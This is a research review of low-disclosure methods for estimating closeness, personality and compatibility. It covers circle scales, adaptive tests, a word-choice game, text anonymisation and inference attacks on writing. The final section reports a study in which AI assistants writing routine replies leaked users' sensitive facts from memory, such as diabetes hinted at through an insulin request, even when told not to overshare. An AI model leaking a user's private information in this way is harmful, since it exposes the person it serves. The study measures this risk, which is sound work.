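The IOS scale measures closeness with a single choice among seven pairs of circles. When Gächter and colleagues asked 452 people about either their closest relationship, a friend or an acquaintance, their answers correlated at 0.67 with scores on the 69-item inventory and at 0.85 with an index that combined several closeness questionnaires.

The scale is less informative about differences among very close relationships. In a separate group of 200 people who all described their closest relationship, the scale's correlation with the 69-item inventory was only 0.41. This is partly because most people in such a group choose heavily overlapping circles, so their scores vary little. The inventory also counts hours together and shared activities, so a devoted couple living in different cities would score low on it but might still choose the most overlapping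 circles.

A third study by Gächter and colleagues shows how well one answer separates different kinds of relationship. The average answer was 5.2 for the closest person, 3.7 for a friend and 2.3 for an acquaintance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 within each group. If the answers roughly follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between two averages would tell a closest person from an acquaintance about 87% of the time, and a friend from an acquaintance about 70%. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 40 people.

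The answers seem fairly stable. *The effectiveness of group interpersonal synchrony in young autistic adults' work environment* cites a correlation of 0.86 between answers given on two occasions, though by only 31 people.

Offering more choices may improve the scale with almost no loss of privacy. Baader and colleagues replaced the seven pictures with a slider that moves the circles together in 11 steps, and tested it on 751 people in Britain. The slider tracked the combined closeness index better than the original scale did. It performed about as well as a two-question method that also asks how far people would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. The slider correlated more strongly than the original scale with all nine benchmarks, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. An answer with 11 options can hold at most 3.5 bits of information, compared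 with 2.8 for seven.

None of these studies compared the IOS scale with the URCS, the twelve-item closeness questionnaire, but there is some reason to expect the two to agree well. *Psychometric Properties of the Unidimensional Relationship Closeness Scale (URCS)* found that the answers of 468 Brazilian students reflected a single underlying dimension. If all twelve items measure much the same thing, one well-chosen question should capture a lot of it.

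### Letting the answers choose the next question

Everyone who takes a fixed questionnaire answers the same questions, including some whose answers are easy to predict from earlier ones. For example, someone who has said they love giving speeches to strangers will almost certainly say they enjoy chatting with friends. An adaptive test skips such questions.

The usual method relies on a formula for each question, which researchers derive beforehand from many people's answers. For a yes-or-no question, the probability that someone with trait level θ says "yes" is

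P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the trait level at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a is how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it. The information that the question provides about a person is

a²P(1 − P)

This is greatest when P is one half, so the best question is one whose answer is hardest to predict. The test then works as follows:

1. Start by assuming that the person is average, with a trait level of 0.
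2. Ask the unused question that provides the most information at the current estimate.
3. Find the trait level that best fits all the answers so far.
4. Stop if the standard error, which is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, is low enough. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose trait levels in the population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every question has a = 2. The first question has b = 0. A "yes" raises the estimate from 0 to 0.52, so the next question should have a b of about 0.52. If the person answers "no" to that one, the estimate falls to 0.17 and the range of plausible levels narrows further.

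A standard error of 0.4 requires total information of 1/0.4² = 6.25. With a = 2, a question whose difficulty matches the person's level provides 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information, so seven questions are enough. If every question's difficulty is one point above or below the person's level, P is 0.12 or 0.88 and each question provides 0.42 units, so the test needs 15 questions.

These counts don't use the population's bell curve as a starting estimate for each person, which would save one or two questions. The quality of the questions matters more. With a = 1, even perfectly targeted questions provide only 0.25 units of information each, so the test needs 25 questions.

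An estimate with a standard error of 0.4 has a correlation of about 0.93 with the trait. The seven answers used to make the estimate can contain at most seven bits of information, less than a third of what ten answers on a five-point scale can contain.

Adaptive testing saves less on real Big Five questionnaires than this example suggests. In 2000, Steven Reise and James Henson used the completed answers of 1,059 people to simulate an adaptive version of the 240-item questionnaire. About four of the eight items on each of its 30 scales reproduced the full scores fairly well, which would halve the questionnaire. But for many scales, giving everyone the same four best items worked about as well. Choosing items to suit each person probably matters less when items have five possible answers, because even a poorly matched item can separate "agree" from "strongly agree".

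Adaptive tests also create a privacy problem that fixed questionnaires don't have, because the choice of questions reveals earlier answers. In the example, someone who sees that the second question had a b of 0.52 rather than −0.52 knows that the first answer was "yes". A company that deletes the answers but keeps a log of all seven questions can still work out the first six answers. The company can avoid this by sending the whole set of questions to the user's phone and letting the phone choose among them.

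A chatbot can also adapt its questions without such formulas, but it may then collect details it doesn't need. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had older language models question simulated users to discover their hidden preferences. In one example, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurant suggestions for Mumbai. One model asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Another first asked about regional dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question. Success rates across the tests ranged from 32% to 98%.

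### Deep questions and small talk

Ratings and yes-or-no answers limit what people can reveal, but most people get to know each other through open-ended questions. Psychologists at Stanford University tested whether some open-ended questions are more informative than others. If so, a system could ask fewer questions.

In *How do we get to know someone?* (2025), Brockbank, Gerstenberg and colleagues first had 185 people rate 235 questions on nine scales, such as how personal each question was and how much it would help them get to know someone. The ratings mostly reflected a single dimension, running from small talk to deep questions.

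Another 188 people wrote answers to three deep questions and three small-talk questions, spending at least two minutes on each. They also rated themselves on 60 scales, including the 44 Big Five items and others on subjects such as politics and religion. GPT-4o predicted each self-rating from the written answers. Brockbank and colleagues also compared its predictions with self-ratings shuffled among participants, to find out how much of its accuracy came from knowledge of people in general.

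| Answers GPT-4o read | Mean squared error | Error with shuffled self-ratings | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small-talk answers | 878 | 1,007 | 13% |
| Three deep answers | 820 | 1,052 | 22% |
| All six answers | 783 | 1,038 | 25% |

Three deep answers were nearly as useful as all six. Deep answers gave slightly more accurate results than small talk, with a typical error of about 28.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.6 for small talk.

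The deep answers also contained more intimate material. One deep answer described pushing oneself to keep working for fear of seeming lazy, while a small-talk answer described a favourite pair of suede boots. Asking three deep questions instead of six mixed ones would halve the number of answers, but it might not reduce how much people disclose.

The advantage of deep questions disappeared in conversation. In *Asking the right questions?* (2026), Brockbank, Dee and colleagues had 279 pairs of strangers text each other for ten minutes. Some pairs chatted freely, and others took turns choosing from a list of either deep or small-talk questions. Each person then predicted their partner's answers to the 44-item inventory, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, 50 other people guessed how a typical person would answer.

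| Type of conversation | Typical error | Probability that predictions beat guesses about a typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 31.8 | 98% |
| Small-talk questions | 32.4 | 67% |
| Deep questions | 32.7 | 31% |

Only the free chat group clearly did better than guessing, and the differences between the three groups were too small to show that the type of conversation mattered. The free chat group was also recruited separately, so something other than the format could explain its slightly better result. People in that group sent more messages, and across all groups, people made better predictions when their partner wrote more.

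Participants' confidence in their predictions had no reliable relationship to their accuracy. They learned something about their partners' agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness, but they were much worse at predicting neuroticism than someone guessing about a typical person. They also tended to think their partners were less neurotic and more extraverted than the partners rated themselves. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that people were managing the impression they made.

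The two studies are compatible. In the first, people wrote to researchers and a language model read the answers, while in the second they wrote to a stranger who could judge them. People in the second study may have answered deep questions more cautiously, or their partners may have missed clues that a language model would have detected. Having a model read the 2026 conversations would help distinguish between these explanations. For now, ratings are better supported than deep questions for estimating personality, since two ratings per trait agree well with a long questionnaire and produce no intimate text.

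### Faking, discomfort and the other person's answer

The most serious objection to direct questions is that people can lie. A job applicant can easily see which answer to "disorganized, careless" an employer would prefer. A questionnaire with two items per trait also has little room to check whether someone's answers are consistent. The TIPI does correct for people who agree with everything. Someone who gives 7 to both "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet" gets an extraversion score of 4, the middle of the scale, because the second item is scored in reverse.

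Faking may be less common with the IOS scale. Good Medicine's printable version, *the inclusion of other in the self scale (ios)*, reproduces the abstract of the 1992 study that introduced the scale. That study found that scores were largely unrelated to the tendency to give socially desirable answers. But research participants usually have no reason to impress anyone, whereas someone whose partner will see the answer might choose the closest circles to avoid an argument.

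Direct questions, particularly about relationships, can also make people uncomfortable. Gächter and colleagues omitted three items on physical intimacy from one of their questionnaires, partly because their ethical review had not covered these items. They also let participants decline to answer. The IOS scale largely avoids the problem because it doesn't ask why two people feel close or what they do together.

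However, one person's answer may not be enough. The IOS studies asked only one person in each relationship, so they don't show how often the two people disagree. Asking both can expose an answer that one of them would rather hide. For example, if an app shows Ana and Ben only their average answer of 4.5, and Ana chose 6, she can work out that Ben chose 3.

Direct questions let people see what they are being asked about before they answer, and refuse or lie if they don't want to reveal it. This makes the method less reliable for an employer, but it gives people control that they lack when software reads their old posts or a chatbot secretly assesses them as they talk.

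That control has limits, because people can't see everything their answers imply. Among the students who took the TIPI, scores on its two emotional stability items had a correlation of −0.52 with scores on a depression questionnaire. The correlation for the longer emotional stability scale was −0.53, so asking fewer questions hardly reduced what could be inferred about depression.

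## The test of a word-choice game for personality and compatibility

The Tacit Understanding Game predicts how compatible two people are from the words they choose, without asking them direct questions. Li and colleagues designed it, drawing on earlier research that seemed to show that one word could be enough to estimate someone's personality.

### Estimating personality from one word

That research used Japanese sound-symbolic words, whose sounds suggest their meaning, such as "howa-howa" for someone soft but unreliable. In *Automatic Estimation of Multidimensional Personality From a Single Sound-Symbolic Word*, Sakamoto, Watanabe and Yamagata (2021) had 32 native speakers rate 126 such words on 50 pairs of opposite adjectives, with ten people rating each word. They then fitted a formula that estimates each rating by adding up values for the word's sounds. For "howa", the values add up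 to −0.304 on a scale from −1 (unreliable) to 1 (reliable).

The formula's estimates followed the average ratings closely, with correlations above 0.75 for 48 of the 50 adjective pairs. However, the researchers had fitted the formula to these same words, and the result shows only that the program can estimate what a word suggests.

In a second test, seven acquaintances described each other with sound-symbolic words, then judged the profiles the program produced from those words. Their average rating was 1.25 on a scale from −3 (absolutely inappropriate) to 3 (completely appropriate). Nobody described themselves, and Sakamoto and colleagues did not compare the profiles with anyone's questionnaire answers. Li and colleagues therefore miscite this work as estimating a person's Big Five traits from a "self-chosen word".

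Iwai, Kawahara and colleagues, in *Development of a Japanese Personality Dictionary based on Psychological Methods*, did connect words with people's own scores. They gave 1,938 people a 20-item personality questionnaire and 537 further personality items, and used the answers to calculate how strongly each item indicates each Big Five trait. But picking words that go with a keyword, as players of the Tacit Understanding Game do, is a much less direct indication of personality than picking a word to describe yourself, which amounts to answering a very short questionnaire.

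### How the game works

The game pairs strangers through a queue, and two people who know each other can play together by entering a shared tag. Each pair plays ten rounds, each on one of 15 themes, such as food, humour or philosophy. In each round, the game shows both players the same 20 words in different orders and randomly decides whether both must pick three, four or five.

The match rate is the number of words both players picked divided by the number each had to pick. Two people who picked at random would have an average match rate of about 20%. A perfect match earns 30, 40 or 50 points, depending on how many words the round required, and a partial match earns a proportional share, so two matches out of four earn 20 points. Players get bonuses for three or five consecutive rounds with a match rate of at least 60%. After each round, the game shows the matching words, and each player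 can share one word that didn't match.

The compatibility prediction comes from a neural network that doesn't use these points. Li and colleagues had too few real players to train it, so they simulated some:

1. A program drew 21 words from a theme. The word closest in meaning to the whole group became the keyword, and the other 20 became the options.
2. The program picked words for two simulated players.
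3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, scored how similarly the two players seemed to understand the keyword, from 0 to 1. Its instructions included examples. For the keyword "technology", the choices "robot, AI, automation" and "nature, soul, intuition" had a score of 0.10.
4. The program grouped the rounds into 400 sessions of ten. Each pair's compatibility was the average of its ten scores.

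The network converts each player's choices in a round, together with the theme and keyword, into 384 numbers that represent their meaning. It averages these over the ten rounds and reduces them to a list of 128 numbers. If the two players' lists are z₁ and z₂, their predicted compatibility is

(z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

This is the cosine similarity of the lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

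The simulated players were not much like people. The program scored the rounds separately and then grouped them by score, so one player's ten rounds did not reflect a consistent personality. The network could learn how Gemini rates the similarity of two sets of words, but not which people get on. It also treats compatibility as similarity, so a talkative person and a good listener might score badly together.

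Li and colleagues had first asked language models to choose words for pairs with a given level of compatibility, but the models' choices were too predictable, which is a known weakness. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) compared word associations from people and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 25 sensitive concepts and found that people's associations varied about 3.4 times as much.

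### What 15 pairs can show

The network had not trained on any real pairs. Li and colleagues tested it on ten couples and five pairs of friends, all nominated by members of their team. (The paper also gives the number of pairs as 16, and the number of simulated rounds as both 4,000 and 6,000.) After playing, both people in each pair filled in the URCS, the twelve-item closeness questionnaire, and the BFI-10.

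Its predictions correlated with the closeness scores at 0.58. With only 15 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.84. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the result, but the true correlation could be anything from very weak to very strong.

The predictions were off by only 0.085 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This sounds accurate, but the pairs' real scores varied little. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 0.123. For predictions with a correlation of r, this error can't be smaller than √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the real scores. The standard deviation was therefore at most

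0.123 / √(1 − 0.58²) = 0.151

Predicting the group's average score for every pair, without using the words, would have given a root-mean-square error equal to that standard deviation. The network's error was therefore at most 19% lower than this baseline.

Li and colleagues also sorted pairs into "compatible" and "not compatible", using a cutoff of 0.75. Only one set of counts matches the percentages they report for 15 pairs.

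| | Network said compatible | Network said not compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible by questionnaire | 10 | 1 |
| Not compatible by questionnaire | 3 | 1 |

A program that called every pair compatible would have done just as well.

| | Network | Calling every pair compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Share of "compatible" predictions that were right | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| Share of compatible pairs found | 90.9% | 100% |
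| F1 score, which combines the previous two | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The network correctly identified only one of the four less compatible pairs, although Li and colleagues treat the 90.9% as evidence that it captures compatibility. The main purpose of a matching system is to distinguish such pairs from the rest.

They also report that a stricter cutoff of 0.80 would raise the share of correct "compatible" predictions to 82.6% and identify 84.8% of compatible pairs. Neither figure is possible with 15 pairs, because no fraction with a denominator of 15 or less rounds to it. The figures may come from the simulated pairs.

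A larger test of the same kind would still have the more basic problem that the pairs already knew each other. Couples usually score about a point higher than friends on the URCS. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of one point, a prediction based only on which pairs were couples would have a correlation of about 0.42 with the scores. The network may have detected only that couples choose more similar words than friends do. Years of living together could make two people's associations more alike, so the similarity might be a result of their closeness and no guide to how well two strangers would get on.

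The procedure could also have influenced the answers. Players saw how well they matched before they rated their closeness, and a good score might make a couple feel closer. A leaderboard offered gift cards to the top five players, which gave people a reason to pick the words they expected their partner to pick. Players who knew each other could also have discussed their choices, since shuffling the words only stopped them from coordinating by position.

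Similar incentives caused problems in the ESP Game, an image-labelling game that helped inspire this one. Two players see the same picture and try to type the same label. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) found that the game encouraged "obvious" labels, and the researchers built a program that played without looking at the pictures. In the Tacit Understanding Game, the obvious choices are the words closest to the keyword, which reveal least about the player.

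Li and colleagues don't report how well the match rate, which the game already calculates in every round, predicts closeness. This is the most useful missing comparison, because it is unclear whether the network adds anything to counting matches.

The evidence on personality is even weaker. Li and colleagues say that some of the network's internal numbers correlated significantly with Big Five traits, but they don't give the correlations. With 128 numbers and five traits, about 32 of the 640 possible correlations would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. They also cite the correlation of 0.58 as evidence that word choices reflect personality, although the URCS measures closeness.

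### Other games and picture tests

Research on another word game suggests that personality has little effect on which words people choose. In Codenames Duet, one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on a board of 25 it refers to. For *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) recorded 794 games played by 153 people and trained language models to predict their choices, with and without information about the players.

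| Information about the players | Guesses predicted by T5 | Guesses predicted by BART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Age, country of origin and whether English is their native language | 67.3 | 65.2 |
| Big Five scores | 65.6 | 63.1 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the predicted words overlap with the real guesses. Knowing players' Big Five traits made almost no difference to the scores, while knowing basic demographic facts raised them slightly. This study predicted choices from traits, whereas a profiler would infer traits from choices. But if a trait barely helps to predict a choice, that choice can't reveal much about the trait. A player of the Tacit Understanding Game makes about 40 choices, so small clues from each could still add up.

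Pictures can work much better if people use them to describe themselves. In *Measuring Personality through Images* (Hilliard, Kazim and colleagues, 2022), 431 people completed the sentence "I am more like…" on their phones by choosing one picture from each of 150 pairs. One pair showed a tidy and a messy email inbox. For the 108 people whose answers were not used to train the scoring formulas, the correlations between picture-based scores and a 120-item questionnaire ranged from 0.60 for agreeableness to 0.78 for extraversion. The formulas used only 68 of the pairs, which people could complete in about two minutes.

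Hilliard and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study that estimated personality from the images people preferred. Its correlations ranged from 0.06 for neuroticism to 0.28 for agreeableness. Differences in the pictures and methods may explain part of the gap, but it also makes sense that people reveal more about their personality when they describe themselves than when they say what they like. Choosing words that go with a keyword seems closer to saying what they like.

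The picture test's designers also left out pictures representing anxiety and depression, so that job applicants would not effectively have to say whether they had a mental health condition. The designers, one of whom worked at the hiring software company HireVue, did not test whether people would get similar scores if they took the test again, or whether applicants would choose pictures to impress an employer.

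Other games collect much more than clicks. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 42 students talked with five AI characters and repeatedly decided whether to cooperate with them or betray them. The game records free conversation, so it is not a low-disclosure method. The students didn't know until afterwards that it was assessing their personality. The best estimates were off by an average of about 0.61 points on a five-point scale. Always guessing the average score would have been off by only about 0.56 points if the students' scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which would be normal for such a questionnaire.

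### The privacy claim

The Tacit Understanding Game collects little data compared with software that reads messages. Players write no free text, hand over no history, and can play with a stranger. Testers called the game "fun" and "surprisingly deep", but the designers' own team nominated them, so they may have been generous.

Li and colleagues also call the data "minimally identifiable", but they did not test what else someone could infer from the choices.

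*Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (Nair, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) shows what such a test could look like. The researchers had 50 people play an ordinary-looking escape room game in virtual reality and tried to infer as much about them as possible. Within minutes, their program accurately inferred more than 25 attributes, including height, age and gender. Some of the puzzles were really tests. One had a solution that people with red-green colour blindness couldn't see, and another measured reaction time, which is related to age.

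A headset records far more than a list of chosen words, so the word game probably reveals much less. But Nair and colleagues also point out that games can make people less careful about privacy, because players concentrate on doing well and don't wonder why a puzzle is there.

Some evidence suggests that simple choices in a game can reveal facts about people that the game doesn't ask for. Hacker and von Ahn designed a game in which two players see the same two images and each clicks on the one they think their partner would prefer. They found that they could predict people's gender from their preferences among a specially chosen set of images.

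Word associations can also reflect age. Durstewitz analysed the first three words people thought of for 25 social and economic concepts, such as "education" and "society". For ten of these concepts, people further apart in age gave significantly less similar answers. The correlations were weak (about 0.20 at most), but each came from a single prompt, and a session of the Tacit Understanding Game has ten prompts.

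The game's published word lists include some words that are revealing in themselves, such as "vegan", "nihilism", "burnout", "introvert" and "extrovert". Someone who picks "vegan" to go with "tofu" may eat meat, so one choice proves little. But a player who repeatedly chooses "introvert" over "extrovert" has come close to answering a personality questionnaire. Removing such words might make the predictions less accurate.

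Other players also see which words matched, and those players may be strangers. The limit of five words at least prevents a cheating player from selecting all 20.

Li and colleagues write that the game "covertly elicits signals" of players' compatibility. Their testers received a guide that explained what data the game would collect and how the researchers would use it, but a dating app or employer might not provide one.

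Inferring closeness from play is more pleasant for people than asking them about it, but it doesn't give them more privacy. Li and colleagues favor inference partly because some pairs of friends felt uncomfortable answering the more intimate items on the URCS. That discomfort may mean that people don't want anyone to know the answers, even if the game estimates them without asking.

### How much a session could reveal

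One session of the game could hold much more information than a short questionnaire, even though the game seems to collect very little. A player who must choose words from a list of 20 has 1,140 possible selections for three words, 4,845 for four and 15,504 for five. Taking base-2 logarithms gives 10.2, 12.2 and 13.9 bits. Since each number of words is equally likely, a round can hold 12.1 bits on average.

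| Method | Calculation | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Understanding Game, one player | 10 rounds × 12.1 bits | 121 bits |
| URCS | 12 × log₂ 7 | 34 bits |
| BFI-10 | 10 × log₂ 5 | 23 bits |
| IOS scale | log₂ 7 | 3 bits |

About 33 bits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a different code, so a session could in principle work like a fingerprint.

The real amount is certainly smaller, because a session would reach the maximum only if every possible selection were equally likely. For the keyword "ocean", far more people will pick "wave" than "stapler". If only eight of the 20 words were plausible in each round and players chose four of those at random, a session would contain 61 bits, about half the maximum.

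Much of the remaining information would reveal nothing lasting about the player. Someone who picks "sail" today might pick "shore" tomorrow, and that variation adds information to the record without revealing anything about their personality or health. The questionnaire figures are upper limits for the same reasons. The table shows that collecting only clicks doesn't guarantee collecting less information, but with only upper limits to compare, it doesn't show that the game reveals five times as much about a person as the BFI-10. The game's choices also range over food, music, morality and work, while the questionnaires' answers are mostly about the target trait.

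### A trial that would settle its worth

A fair test of compatibility would use people who have not yet met, and speed-dating events already produce suitable data. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) used such data to test a different method, in which language models act out an interaction between two people before judging their compatibility.

Pairs of strangers could play the word game without seeing their scores, then spend some time together. Each person would say privately whether they wanted to meet again, and those who stayed in touch could fill in the URCS some months later. The researchers would compare the network's predictions with those based on the match rate and on the similarity of the pair's BFI-10 answers.

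If the true correlation were 0.3, a trial would need about 85 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 320 pairs to estimate it to within roughly 0.1. It would need more pairs if each person met several others, as at a speed-dating event, because those pairs would not be independent.

The same trial could test how much private information the word choices reveal. Players would tell the researchers their age, religion, diet, politics and mental health history in confidence. A second team would then try to predict these facts from players' word choices and, separately, from their BFI-10 answers, testing only on players whose data it had not used for training. If people played again a few weeks later, the team could also check whether their predicted traits stayed the same and whether it could recognise returning players from their word choices alone.

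The game would be a good low-disclosure method if it predicted compatibility better than ten open questions without revealing more about other matters. If the match rate predicted compatibility as well as the network does, the company would not need to collect the words. The players' phones could compare their choices privately and report only the number of matches.

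## Tests of removing clues from text before it is shared

Questionnaires and word games limit what people can reveal, but someone who wants advice about a rash or help with a difficult email has to write freely. That person can still delete or reword parts of the text before sharing it, or have software do it.

The simplest tools replace names, phone numbers and addresses with labels. This makes it harder to identify the writer, but the remaining text may still reveal where they live or what work they do.

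### Using a model's guesses to find the clues

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models text from real Reddit profiles and asked for facts such as the writer's age, location and income. The best accuracy was 85% for a model's first guess and 95% when any of three guesses counted. Existing anonymisation tools did not protect the writers effectively.

In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues turned their earlier attack into a defence. One language model guesses facts about the writer and explains which words led to each guess. A model then changes those words, and the guessing starts again on the new text. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) builds on this approach. Its prompts allow "my husband and I" to become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I", because the rewriting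 should remove information without inventing any.

Staab and colleagues tested the method with 13 language models. It beat commercial anonymisers at hiding facts and keeping the text useful, and participants in a separate 50-person study clearly preferred its versions. But the method can only remove clues that the guessing model detects, so text that was safe from the models of 2024 may not be safe from current ones.

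Comparing guesses made from a text before and after it is rewritten is also a good way to test other tools. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests a tool this way that removes only what the writer's purpose doesn't require. This test is stricter than the one used for Attribution Shield, where judges only had to pick the less personal of two wordings.

Sending a text to a company's model to be anonymised discloses it to that company. *GRASP* (2026) therefore trains one small model to guess what a text reveals, rewrite it and check that it still makes sense, all on the user's device.

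### People's own rewrites

People could protect themselves without such tools if they could tell what their writing reveals. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 240 Americans could tell what short comments reveal. Each participant read four comments and judged how likely a language model was to infer each of eight facts about the writer, such as age, location, occupation and relationship status. The researchers knew the right answers because they used artificial comments, each of which revealed only one of the eight facts.

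Participants recognised the revealing fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

A second score gave equal weight to recognising the revealing fact and ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58 out of 1. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.40 for random answers, but anyone who answered "likely" to everything, or "unlikely" to everything, would have scored 0.50. The participants therefore showed little insight.

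The researchers then told participants which fact each comment revealed and asked them to hide that fact without changing the comment's meaning. They gave ChatGPT the same task. They also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in prompts and replaces them with labels or makes them more general.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
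| Participants | 27.6% |
| Rescriber, using labels | 24% |
| Rescriber, using general terms | 12% |

Rescriber's percentages cover only the 78% of comments in which it found personal details. If the other comments count as failures, its rates fall to about 19% and 9%. The comparison puts Rescriber at a disadvantage because it is meant to remove details that people state and, unlike the participants, it wasn't told which fact to hide. People aren't told this in everyday life either, so they would probably succeed less often than the participants did.

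A rewrite has to change the words that reveal the personal detail. One comment said that since turning 30, the writer had got more respect for driving people around, which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed "driving them around" to giving them "rides", which didn't hide the occupation, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. Another comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the monarch and the ornate halls still pointed to Munich. A participant hid the location by also changing the monarch to a "man" and removing "ornate".

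Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by method. They aimed to choose equal numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates in this sample are too high. The last column of the table shows the rates adjusted to match the overall success rate of 27.6%, assuming that exactly half the sample succeeded.

| Method | Share of rewrites using it | Success in the sample | Adjusted success |
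|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% | 18% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% | 40% |
| Using more general terms | 19% | 67% | 43% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% | 49% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% | 35% |

Only about 14 rewrites used ambiguity and 12 used false or irrelevant details, so it is unclear which of the last four methods is best. But paraphrasing, the most popular method, was clearly the worst.

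Being careful about privacy may not be enough either. In *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Simón and Wilson built a simulated social network in which a language model profiled people accurately, even though many considered themselves protective of their data.

### Searching for the least revealing prompt

Deleting too much makes a chatbot's answer useless, so the search by Zhou and colleagues checks the answer after each change to the prompt. Suppose Ana writes, "I'm Ana, a student at CMU in Pittsburgh. Where can I get a cheap dinner?" The search would work as follows:

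1. A language model finds the personal details, which are Ana, CMU and Pittsburgh.
2. The program tries deleting each detail on its own, then making it more general. If both changes spoil the answer, it will always keep that detail. Here it doesn't have to keep any, because CMU gives away the city when "Pittsburgh" is missing, and "Pittsburgh" is enough when "CMU" is missing.
3. The program deletes all three details and sends the result to the chatbot.
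4. Another model compares the new answer with the answer to Ana's original prompt. If the new one is not good enough, the program creates several less private versions. In each, it moves one detail a single step, from deleted to general or from general to the original wording.
5. A small model picks the version that people would probably consider most private, and the program tries that one next. It stops at the first version that gets a good answer.

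With every detail deleted, the chatbot can't name any restaurants, and "a city in Pennsylvania" doesn't help it much. The search might stop at a version that includes Pittsburgh but leaves out Ana's name and university. Each detail can be kept, made vaguer or deleted, so three details allow 27 versions and ten allow 59,049. Trying the versions in a sensible order therefore saves a lot of time.

The table shows what the search did with the details in everyday prompts.

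| Model answering the prompt | Details deleted | Made more general | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (the smallest tested) | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

The small model's need for detail matters less for privacy because it can run on the user's own device.

Zhou and colleagues also had two other language models try to recover the hidden details from the remaining text. Across four sets of prompts, these models recovered 3% to 8% of the deleted details and 6% to 15% of those that the search had made more general. These rates are encouraging, but both models were weak by current standards, and a stronger one might recover more. A guess also counted only if it named the original detail, though an outsider could learn something useful from a near miss.

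When language models chose what to remove without the search, they left in too much, often by making details more general when they could have deleted them. In one set of real chats, Mistral Small 3.1 did this with 97% of the details, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet left 61% unchanged.

The best way to handle sensitive details also depends on the task. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed sensitive statements from 384 prompts and had another model score the chatbot's answers. Removing health information made answers worse in personal conversations, where that information helped the chatbot respond with empathy, but made almost no difference when the user wanted a specific task done. For such tasks, replacing health information with invented details was much worse than deleting it, because the chatbot could then base its answer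 on the wrong illness.

Liu and colleagues also point out that details overlap, so someone who deletes a mention of studying but still calls themselves a student has hidden very little. But their evidence for this is indirect, because they measured the quality of the answers and not what an outsider could infer from the prompts.

### Clues in an assistant's replies

An AI assistant that writes to other people for a user can reveal facts from its memory that the user never meant to share. In October 2026, Huang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *InferPriv* with ten invented users. Each user's memory contained 27 ordinary entries, and the researchers added three that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or a low income. Five language models then answered routine messages about matters such as hotels, flights and company dinners. Another model read only the reply and made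 up to three guesses about the sender's private characteristics.

In one example, a coordinator invites Paula, who has type 1 diabetes, to a conference and asks whether the hotel should know about any special requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol's reply never mentions diabetes but asks for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin", and the guessing model's first guess is diabetes.

A guess could also be right by chance, or because of something else in the user's memory. As a control, the assistants therefore answered the same messages without the three sensitive entries. In Paula's case, the guessing model then never suggested diabetes and guessed only that she was vegetarian. The researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses without the sensitive entries from the rate with them. For example, if the guesses were right in 30% of cases with the entries and 5% without, the reported rate would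 be 25%. The researchers counted only cases where the assistant could do the task without using the sensitive entries.

Paula's reply came from a basic prompt. The researchers also tried a privacy-aware prompt, which told the assistants not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model, with the privacy-aware prompt | Fact stated | Fact inferred, one guess | Fact inferred, three guesses |
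|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

The first three models almost never stated the sensitive fact, but the guessing model could still infer it in 16% to 25% of cases. These rates are higher than the risk from a single reply, because each assistant wrote five replies per case and a case counted if any of them revealed the fact. If each reply independently had the same chance of revealing the fact, a rate of 25% would mean about 6% per reply.

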